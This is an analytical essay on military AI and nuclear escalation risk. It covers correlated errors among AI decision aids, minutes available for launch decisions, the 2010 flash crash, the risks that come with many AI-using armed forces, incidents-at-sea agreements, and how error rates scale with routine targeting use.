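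The evidence applies more directly to decision-support systems that use language models to summarise intelligence or compare plans. Suppose one model condenses reports about a building, another recommends striking it and a third reviews the recommendation. If the first wrongly describes the building as a barracks, the others may be unable to discover the mistake. Even if the reviewer could read the original reports, it might misread them in the same way. Buying the three models from different companies would help, but not as much as if their errors were fully independent.

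### People share errors too

Adding a person does not guarantee an independent check either, because officers go to the same academies, learn the same doctrine and read the same intelligence. The experiment with 27 programs is good evidence for this, because people made all the shared mistakes in it.

Spiro's results suggest that models may have learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, the forecasting site's users tended to go wrong in the same subject areas as the models later did, though this is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five areas. Spiro also cites earlier research that puts the correlation between individual human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. This is much lower than the figures for the models, but it comes from different questions. If human checkers' misses were correlated to the same degree, that would be enough to rule out a one-in-a-million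 safeguard.

Adding people can also make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. Each new guard might help a thief, and guards who expect their colleagues to be watching may watch less carefully. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Bunn's reply also applies to adding a second operator or a second model.

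Two officers with the same training can still notice different things, and one may be more tired or more sceptical than the other. Identical programs given identical data will usually make the same mistake, and a faulty update can reach every headquarters on the same day. But engineers can look for shared failures by testing a program on a million cases, which is impossible with a watch officer, and then correct every copy.

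On balance, the counterargument is right that being human does not by itself make someone an independent check, but this does not mean software can replace people without loss. The officers who rejected the false displays of 1979 and 1980 had a second way to get the data, and a system that gave every officer the same AI-generated summary would remove it.

### Restoring independence

The most reliable way to make a check independent is to use a sensor that works on a different physical principle, as when an infrared satellite backs up a radar. But if one program merges the data from both sensors before anyone has looked at it, an error in that program can corrupt both sets of data. At least one route from each sensor to the people making the assessment should therefore avoid the shared software.

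For software, different data probably matter more than different suppliers. Two detectors are more likely to fail separately if their developers use different recordings, write their own simulations and test against different cases. Even then, Knight and Leveson's results suggest that some inputs are inherently hard, so developers have to measure joint failures rather than assume that separate work will prevent them.

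An officer adds an independent check by seeing evidence that the software has not processed. Ideally the officer would record a judgement before seeing the software's conclusion, because seeing it first could lead the officer to repeat the software's mistake. This is practical for a few photographs of a building but much less so for thousands of radar returns. An officer given a small selection of those returns would depend on whatever had selected them.

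Simple devices can also help because it is easier to know how they might fail. Leveson argues in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the most successful complex systems of the past had simple designs and were built by rigorous methods. Her example is the prevention of accidental nuclear explosions, which relied on simple mechanical parts. A mechanical safety switch cannot share a programming error with the computer that controls the weapon, but it also cannot detect a false warning.

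Independent checks will sometimes disagree, and designers have to decide what happens then. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals. Whenever they disagreed, the lights turned red, which was safe because the trains stopped. In a planned strike on a building, holding fire is often the comparable safe response, because the commander can usually look again later.

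Missile warning has no such obvious safe state. If each of three independent sensors misses one real attack in 100, a rule requiring all three to report an attack would miss about three in 100. The rule would greatly reduce false alarms, but planners who fear losing their missiles on the ground may prefer to act on two reports or even one.

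## Minutes for a decision and machine speed

A check on a missile warning is useless if its result arrives after the leader has had to act. Cold War leaders had time to think about some decisions but not others, so the common contrast between a slow Cold War and fast wars run by AI is only half right. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, but a missile warning on any of those days would have left Kennedy only minutes. Shanahan notes that leaders today may have days or weeks for some nuclear decisions but only minutes for launch on warning.

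### The time budget for a nuclear decision

The time left for judgement is the warning time minus the time that every other step takes:

judgement = warning time − detection − assessment − communication − execution

Warning time runs from the enemy's launch to impact. Communication means reaching the president and explaining the options, and execution means sending the order and launching the missiles.

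According to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, an intercontinental missile from Russia takes just under 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps 15. In November 1979, American officers needed almost six minutes to rule a warning false. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order, but a missile that has just left its silo is still close to the explosions meant to destroy it. A 1975 RAND study, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

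| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and assessment, at the speed of 1979 | −6 | −6 |
| Execution, until missiles reach high altitude | −7 | −7 |
| Left for reaching the president, explaining the options and judgement | 17 | 2 |

Halving the flight time cuts the time left to decide by almost nine-tenths, because the other steps take as long as before. With the full flight time, waiting about ten minutes for the ground radars reduces the time to decide from 17 minutes to 13.

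The two-minute figure is a worst case. American missile silos are far inland, so a submarine missile would take longer to reach them than to reach Washington. If the missile were aimed at Washington, the president would have to decide before it hit, because getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). An order can go out within a minute, so by the same calculation the president would have about eight minutes to decide.

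Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, put it at ten minutes at most, according to The Japan Times (2017). A book review in New Politics gives Annie Jacobsen's figure of six. Brown and Jeffrey Lewis quote a maximum of twelve, but a timeline that Lewis introduces leaves "at best 2-3 minutes". Missile flight times are well known, so the disagreement is probably about how long the conferences and briefings would take, and no president has ever joined one for a real attack.

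These figures all assume launch on warning. The United States adopted that posture in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, because planners feared that a Soviet strike would leave it unable to retaliate. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 had already suggested firing on warning as the "best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at the silos, even though those missiles left the least time for judgement.

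Brown and Lewis propose that the president order plans in which US forces wait for days or longer before retaliating, so that missile flight time no longer limits the decision. They prefer this to physical measures such as covering silos with soil or removing warheads, because two countries that had taken such measures might race to make their missiles ready again in a crisis. Changing the plans avoids that race, but a country that waits could lose its silo-based missiles and perhaps its leaders. According to a study by IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, using the weapons promptly might help in some circumstances, including when they are about to be lost, but a president can always choose to wait and gather more information.

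### How AI changes the budget

Horowitz sets out arguments on both sides. The optimistic one is that software could recognise a launch faster than people can and so "buy back time" for the leader to think more carefully, with less pressure to launch on a false warning. Agahi adds that AI could improve how information is verified and presented, which might also shorten the briefing.

In the table above, cutting detection and assessment from six minutes to one would raise the time remaining from 17 minutes to 22 for an intercontinental missile and from two to seven for a submarine missile, so the proportional gain is greatest where warning is shortest. But in 1979 officers spent those six minutes comparing the display with data from satellites and radars. If the software is fast because it skips that comparison, the president gains five minutes to consider a less reliable warning and has no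 good way to spot a technical fault in it. A faster computer also can't bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner.

The pessimistic argument begins with conventional war. Armed forces adopt AI partly to act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz points out that a government facing such a force may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then choose to launch on warning, or to give lower commanders advance authority to fire (pre-delegation). Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all adding AI tools to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage", and leaders on each side may feel they have to keep pace.

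Horowitz has doubts about this argument too. States already plan for nuclear decisions in the middle of a conventional defeat, with little time and under great stress. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons. These reasons are weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could then damage the nuclear ones. Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is in that capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of rapid escalation.

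Horowitz says there is no empirical evidence to settle the matter, but simple arithmetic supports the pessimists on one point. Faster detection and assessment can save at most the few minutes those steps now take, while a government that was willing to wait for days loses nearly all of its time if it decides to launch on warning. Automated retaliation might also relieve the pressure on leaders, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

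### Evidence, thought and contact

Leaders can use a delay to find new evidence, to think, or to contact the opponent. In October 1962 they did all three. American aircraft brought back new photographs, Kennedy's advisers moved from favouring air strikes to favouring a blockade, and Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters. A missile warning leaves time to gather a little new evidence, but hardly any time to think and probably too little to contact the opponent usefully.

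New evidence matters most when the original report is wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced using AI, that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response. AI may have helped create the error, but ships move slowly, so the situation itself did not require an answer within minutes.

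More time for thought is less certain to help. Slovic and Lin (2020) distinguish fast thinking, which relies on gut feeling, from slow thinking, which relies on careful analysis and often numbers. Horowitz notes that time pressure pushes people towards fast thinking. However, people can misjudge accurate information even when no missile is on its way, as Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026).

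Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner without further American troop deaths. Of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of those told that it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

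Survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do, since the participants had nothing at stake. But the result suggests that the options offered can matter as much as the time available to study them. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of responses. If every item on the menu is a strike, commanders may spend an extra five minutes choosing between strikes, so the designers should at least include the option of waiting for more evidence.

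Slovic and Lin also worry that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In one imaginary exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as hostile preparation. A more accurate detector would not help. The official needs time to consider other explanations, or a way to ask the other side.

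Contact with the other side is slow because it depends on two governments, but arrangements made in advance can partly make up for the delay. In January 1995 Russia reportedly mistook a research rocket, launched from Norway to study the northern lights, for a missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the nuclear command suitcase. Brown and Lewis recount that Yeltsin and President Clinton later planned a joint centre for exchanging data on missile launches. The centre never opened, despite years of effort and an attempt by the Obama administration to revive the plan.

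Machine-speed combat restricts some of the three uses of time more than others. Software can compare readings from two sensors in a fraction of a second, so an automated weapon can still check evidence that its own side already has, but it can't wait for evidence that takes an hour to collect. During an individual engagement, people have no time to think or to contact the opponent. Between engagements, commanders and governments could still have hours or days for all three uses, unless they choose to run the whole campaign at the speed of its fastest weapons.

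### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC, which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, gave the official account in their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

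Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth more than $4 billion according to Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010). The program was set to keep its sales to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, with no limit on price. Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* reports that the fund manager had made a sale this large only once before. That sale, done partly by people, took five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

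High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the higher volume made the fund manager's program sell faster. Each program followed its instructions, and from 2:41 to 2:44 the price fell by about 3%. By 2:45, investors who wanted to get rid of contracts had sold about 80,000 net, while those who wanted to keep them had bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

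At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, explained that traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders. The price then steadied and began to rise, even though the fund manager's program, which had set off the fall, went on selling until 2:51. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The pause helped because it gave new buy orders time to arrive and meet the sell orders already waiting.

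The timing is strong evidence that the pause stopped the fall in futures, although a single case can't rule out that prices would have turned anyway. But the pause did not repair the whole market. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. A separate crisis in individual shares also began at about 2:45. In June the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

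A military version of this loop could start when one country's drones move closer to a border and the other's air-defence software responds by switching on its targeting radars. The drones' software would then class the radars as a threat and call for more drones. Each side's software would be reacting to the other's, and the confrontation would escalate without either government having decided to escalate it.

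### Why nobody can pause a war for both sides

Every E-Mini order goes through one exchange. According to the SEC, this allowed investigators to assemble all the relevant data within weeks. It also allowed one computer to halt all E-Mini trading at once. Traders had accepted the exchange's rules in advance, and nobody could profit by trading there while others were halted. Shares trade in many places, so a uniform halt needed a regulator with authority over every trading venue.

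Two armies at war have no common exchange or regulator. If only one pauses, the other can attack freely. Neither can see the other's orders, so neither can be sure within five seconds, or even five hours, that the other has stopped. They also can't undo a mistaken strike the way an exchange can cancel clearly mistaken trades.

A government can still build pauses into its own systems. Kimball suggests that nuclear states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Such limits would weaken a country less if they applied only to attack. A country could require a new order before its drones crossed a border while its missile defences kept working, and an opponent would gain little from the delay.

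Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. These exchanges would take place over weeks or months, so they could not interrupt a loop of automatic reactions already under way. But they could help each side recognise the other's automatic reactions as automatic, and so be slower to treat them as deliberate attacks.

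### Automatic by necessity or by choice

Some military functions have to be automatic because the enemy sets the deadline. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 25 seconds, and the ship needs several of those seconds to aim and fire. A person can decide beforehand when to switch the defences on and what they may shoot at, but would hardly have time to approve each shot. Automatic fire can still be dangerous even when it is necessary, as the Patriot losses of 2003 show.

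Choosing buildings to bomb tomorrow is different, because the attacker sets the pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Where the targets are fixed, commanders can solve that problem by approving fewer each day. They would give up some speed, but speed may be worth less than they think. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, said that leaders had conflated speed and scale with military victory. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and the war was still going on nearly nine months later.

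Many cases fall between these two. A mobile missile launcher may drive away before a second analyst has looked at the picture, so the deadline is real. But if the launcher is not about to fire, missing it loses an opportunity and perhaps means another search, while hitting a lorry by mistake kills the people in it. A commander who automates that decision chooses to accept more mistaken strikes in return for fewer missed launchers.

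How much choice a country has about launching on warning depends on whether its weapons would survive an attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive can let the warning time run out and still retaliate, so its ten-minute deadline is largely a choice. A country with a few missiles at known sites has much less freedom to wait.

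## Two superpowers and many AI users

Between 1945 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of smaller wars, none of which grew into a direct war between the two. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that the danger of escalation was high throughout and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes only barely.

They think four conditions made this possible. Washington and Moscow had developed direct channels over decades of crises. They usually had hours to decide what to do, although a missile warning would have left only minutes. Each recognised the other's red lines, the acts that could bring a nuclear response. A client's actions also did not automatically commit the superpower that supported it, and the superpower had time to restrain the client or deny involvement.

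Most of these conditions are easier to meet with one main opponent. American officials could spend whole careers studying Soviet forces, and when something alarming happened they usually knew which government to call. The two governments could also negotiate limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles without involving other countries. Both limits are among the Cold War examples that the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists.

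### Was the danger managed or low?

Kempkey and colleagues treat the chance that smaller wars lead to a great-power war as the product of four terms: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm things down fail. The absence of such a great-power war so far shows only that the product was small. They believe it was small because efforts to calm things down rarely failed, even though the other three terms were not small.

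Some of the evidence Kempkey and colleagues cite fits this claim better than the rest. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war brought the superpowers to a heightened nuclear alert during a supposed thaw. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies, and found that the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41.4% of them. Kempkey and colleagues also cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in US warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but these are weak evidence about proxy wars, and officers resolved nearly all such alarms early.

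A fairly small loss of skill or time for defusing confrontations could make war much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the Cold War produced 25 dangerous confrontations and governments had a 97% chance of defusing each one. They would get through all 25 without war 47% of the time. With a 90% chance of defusing each, that falls to 7%.

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge good counterarguments. States often use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly. Russia did this in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the sharp escalation with NATO came in 2022, when Russia abandoned proxies and invaded. The long run of successes may also mean that crisis management is robust, and AI could improve it through better warning and communication. They conclude that AI-enabled proxy conflict is "somewhat likely" to make great-power war more probable, but that the increase may be small.

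They are probably right that restraining clients has become harder. At least six outside states provide material support in Sudan's civil war, so a faction that loses one patron may find another. In the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union backed India and the United States leaned towards Pakistan, so their claim that the two countries now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time is less convincing.

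### Counting pairs and accidents

A group of *n* actors contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have a crisis. If each actor has an independent 1% chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Actors | Pairs | Chance of at least one serious accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% |
| 9 | 36 | 9% |
| 30 | 435 | 26% |

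Nine states have nuclear weapons. Roughly thirty armed forces make serious use of AI, and the number could be higher. Horowitz notes that sixty countries have endorsed the US-led political declaration on responsible military AI.

The number of pairs is much larger than the number of likely crises. Britain and France are one of the 36 nuclear pairs, and nobody plans for a war between them. By a rough count, seven of the 36 are serious military rivalries: Russia with the United States, Britain and France; the United States with China and North Korea; and India with China and Pakistan. Research cited by Kempkey and colleagues found that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars. That share of 435 pairs would be about 22, which is still far more than one.

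Counting pairs also leaves out how one rivalry affects another. China may build missiles with the United States in mind, but India will respond to the same missiles, and Pakistan will respond to India.

The chance of at least one accident is 26% only if each of the thirty actors has a 1% risk. If four do and the other 26 have a 0.1% risk, the chance falls to 6.4%. Most accidents would also be local. A drone that hits the wrong house kills the people inside, but it is unlikely to start a major war unless it involves a great power's forces or a very tense border. Mexican drug cartels are an extreme case of users who can do much harm without endangering the world. Their drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite.

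The risks are not independent if many armed forces buy the same software. Suppose thirty armed forces use one program, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault causes an accident for all of them. The chance of any accident in a year is then 1%, compared with 26% if each force had its own independent 1% risk. The average number of accidents a year is 0.3 in both cases, but with shared software all thirty would happen at once. Thirty simultaneous accidents could be much worse than thirty separate ones, because governments might mistake them for a coordinated attack.

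Still, the calculation is useful for setting a standard, because a safety record that was tolerable for two superpowers may be inadequate for thirty armed forces. For thirty equal users to be as safe together as two users with a 1% annual risk each, all thirty would need to cut their individual risk to about 0.067% a year, or one accident in 1,500 years.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

Some of the change since the Cold War has nothing to do with AI. Five states had nuclear weapons by 1964, and nine have them now. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

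The United States and Russia still dominate the nuclear order by warhead count, with about 83% of the total, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. China's arsenal is much smaller but is growing faster than any other. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 600 warheads, with more in production, while *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports an estimate of 620. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired, and a replacement covering only those two countries would not limit China.

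More Chinese warheads do not necessarily make a crisis more dangerous. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that Washington and Beijing may take more interest in stability once each is sure the other could retaliate after a first strike. But the Cold War and the age of military AI differ in their nuclear rivalries as well as their technology, so even if a future crisis among three large nuclear powers went badly, AI might have had little to do with it.

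### A weapon made by states and a technology sold by companies

Nuclear weapons are scarce because making them takes rare material, large plants and, so far, government backing. AI is a general-purpose technology that companies develop mostly for civilian customers. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They think the differences between the technologies matter more than the similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can watch for that step. AI has no comparable step separating civilian use from weapons use, because a model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help someone make a nerve agent. A company also cannot recall the copies of a model it has released openly.

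The political scientist Erica Lonergan sees AI as more like electricity than nuclear weapons, because armed forces build it into many other things. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) adds that a government trying to deter some use of AI may have to influence private firms, whose interests differ from those of states. That problem hardly arose with missiles, which governments owned and controlled.

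Other researchers defend the comparison, though mostly for more modest purposes than copying nuclear treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use that history as a source of concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what fails, or evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which Moscow rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A government drafting an AI agreement can learn from that rejection even if the two technologies are very different.

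Some defenders go further and look for a physical ingredient that governments could control, as they control uranium and plutonium. The obvious candidate is the advanced chips needed to train and run large models. Klyman and Piliero agree that chips are a real similarity, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a model can spread once it has been trained.

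The critics have the better case against using nuclear non-proliferation as a template for AI in general, but their objections matter much less for many of the safeguards inside a command system. For example, an officer needs a second sensor to check a warning regardless of whether a ministry or a company wrote the software.

The commercial origin of AI matters more for relations between patrons and clients. A superpower could refuse to supply missiles, and the client might have had no other supplier. Software is harder to withhold when the client can download it or buy it from another country's firms. The patron keeps some leverage because software can't destroy anything without weapons, and satellites, combat aircraft and long-range missiles are still expensive. Small drones are cheap, so a patron's control over them is likely to weaken first.

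### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement did

The best-known Cold War model for handling dangerous encounters is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US and Soviet navies adopted in May 1972. It set rules of conduct for ships and aircraft operating close to one another. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also generally had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review how the agreement was working. In 1973 they added a promise not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

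The negotiators succeeded partly by leaving the text vague. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets had to accept the American position that it should describe conduct in general terms and not specify distances.

CNAS finds that collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe after the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz says the agreement only "mildly" reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Both can be right, because few major wars have begun with a collision at sea.

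The annual meeting continued for decades. In 1980, when relations were poor, American officials wanted to raise several incidents, including one involving the landing ship *Harlan County*. A legal adviser argued that they should use the review because it existed to seek redress for violations. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary INCSEA celebrations* (2022) recounts that the delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish social events. The two navies were still holding these consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

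The agreement also spread, but slowly and one pair of countries at a time. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed separate agreements with Moscow. Britain was the second, in 1986, fourteen years after the United States, and Turkey signed in 2004. Those twelve countries and Russia form 78 possible pairs, but twelve agreements covered the pairs that mattered most, because NATO members did not need protection from one another. A large number of possible pairs is therefore less of an obstacle to agreements than it first appears.

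### Extending the rules to autonomous systems

The existing rules do not fully cover drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it. The drone crashed. CNAS (2024) notes that the fighter's behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

CNAS's longer report judges that agreements closing that gap probably would not have prevented the drone collision, because they cannot stop a state that wants to break them. Such agreements work when both sides want to avoid trouble. India and China had agreed to limit forces and weapons along their border, and their soldiers still killed one another there in 2020. But they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

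Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would also face the problem that nobody can tell by watching a drone whether a person or a program is steering it. Klyman and Piliero point out that the 1972 agreement restrained behaviour rather than technology, which helped it last as technology changed. A rule that drones must keep clear of crewed aircraft could work the same way, since an observer can see whether a drone has obeyed it without knowing who or what is steering.

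But the vagueness that helped the negotiators in 1972 could cause trouble with autonomous systems. A captain can judge what it means to stay well clear of another ship, but a programmer has to turn that into distances and speeds, or train a system on examples, and two countries may do this differently. An agreement for autonomous systems might therefore need the numbers that the earlier one left out, and armed forces may not want to reveal them.

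Even with good rules, one side would struggle to persuade the other that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz thinks an agreement would work best in peacetime, when governments have more reason to tell each other about such failures. CNAS recommends a standard signal that a country has lost control of a drone. The signal could prevent a misunderstanding, but a country could also send it falsely to excuse a deliberate intrusion.

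When Trump and Xi agreed on their AI safety channel in September, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification. It is uncertain whether anyone will answer in a crisis. CNAS observed in 2024 that Beijing seemed to treat military communication links as a reward for better American behaviour, even though such links are most useful when relations are at their worst.

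An AI incident could also leave a government unsure who was responsible, which was seldom a problem when radar tracked a missile from Siberia. American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The cause could be a third country, a criminal group or a malfunctioning program. Beijing could deny responsibility over a direct line, but it would do the same if it were guilty. The line would be more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand on what technical evidence they would exchange.

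A single agreement among all the major users looks unlikely for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Narrower rules have a better chance, because many navies already use a common code for encounters at sea, and CNAS proposes extending it to uncrewed vessels. Annual reviews and crisis lines take more effort, so governments could reserve them for the most hostile pairs of countries. Red lines are the hardest to reproduce, because the superpowers learned each other's through years of dangerous experience, and thirty armed forces whose software keeps changing would have much more to learn.

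Safety technology avoids the problem of pairs because each country can install it without a treaty with every rival. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the United States sharing permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests looking for an AI equivalent that would make a rival's systems safer without making them more effective, but says it is technically unclear how this could work. A lock doesn't improve a weapon's aim, but a method that stops targeting software from mistaking a bus for a missile launcher also makes it better at finding launchers.

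## Weapons never fired and systems used every day

The number of accidents a military system causes depends on how often people use it as well as how reliable it is. The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the system can err. If commanders strike 1,000 targets a day and one target in 10,000 is wrong, they will make about one mistake every ten days.

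That pace is realistic. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day and had hit 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. Two years earlier, on one night in February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, notes that these were the first individual strikes for which the US military publicly credited Maven's algorithms.

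No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so nuclear launch systems have not been used in war since then. Nuclear warning systems have been used much more, because officers regularly have to decide whether a signal is a threat.

| Occasion | Number | Errors to expect at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to use nuclear weapons since August 1945 | 0 | 0 |
| US missile display conferences in 1979 | 78 | 0.008 |
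| US targets on one night in February 2024 | 85 | 0.009 |
| Targets on the first day of the Iran war | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Targets in the first month of the Iran war | 13,000 | 1.3 |

These numbers depend on what counts as an occasion. Warning satellites scan continuously, so their software has chances to mistake something for a missile far more often than officers hold conferences. Counting only the targets that commanders struck leaves out those that software proposed and people rejected. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, since a single mistaken nuclear launch could kill more people than every mistaken strike in a long conventional war.

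### What routine use can teach

Daily use produces evidence about error rates that nuclear launch never could. By the rule of three, 30,000 decisions without an error put the error rate below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day makes that many decisions in a month. American warning officers held 78 conferences in 1979. At that rate, they would have needed about 385 years to reach 30,000.

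Routine use also lets militaries correct errors. If investigators find that one target was wrong because its file was out of date, they can check the other files for the same fault before the next strike.

Both benefits depend on someone finding out which decisions were wrong. Suppose reviewers discover only a fraction *d* of the errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that they find none in *n* decisions is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and the highest rate compatible with a clean record becomes about 3/(*nd*). If reviewers would notice one error in five, 30,000 apparently clean decisions show only that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000. At 1,000 targets a day, the system could still make an error every two days.

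Errors are hard to discover in a war because the evidence is often under rubble in enemy territory. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

Experience with Maven so far gives little reason to assume that use alone brings improvement. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. The rise does not prove that the software caused it, because the pace or aims of a campaign can change at the same time.

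### Why a clean record may not carry over

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies only to decisions like those in the record. If 300 of the 30,000 decisions concerned targets in a dust storm, those 300 show only that the error rate in dust storms is below about 1 in 100. If none did, the record provides no evidence about dust storms.

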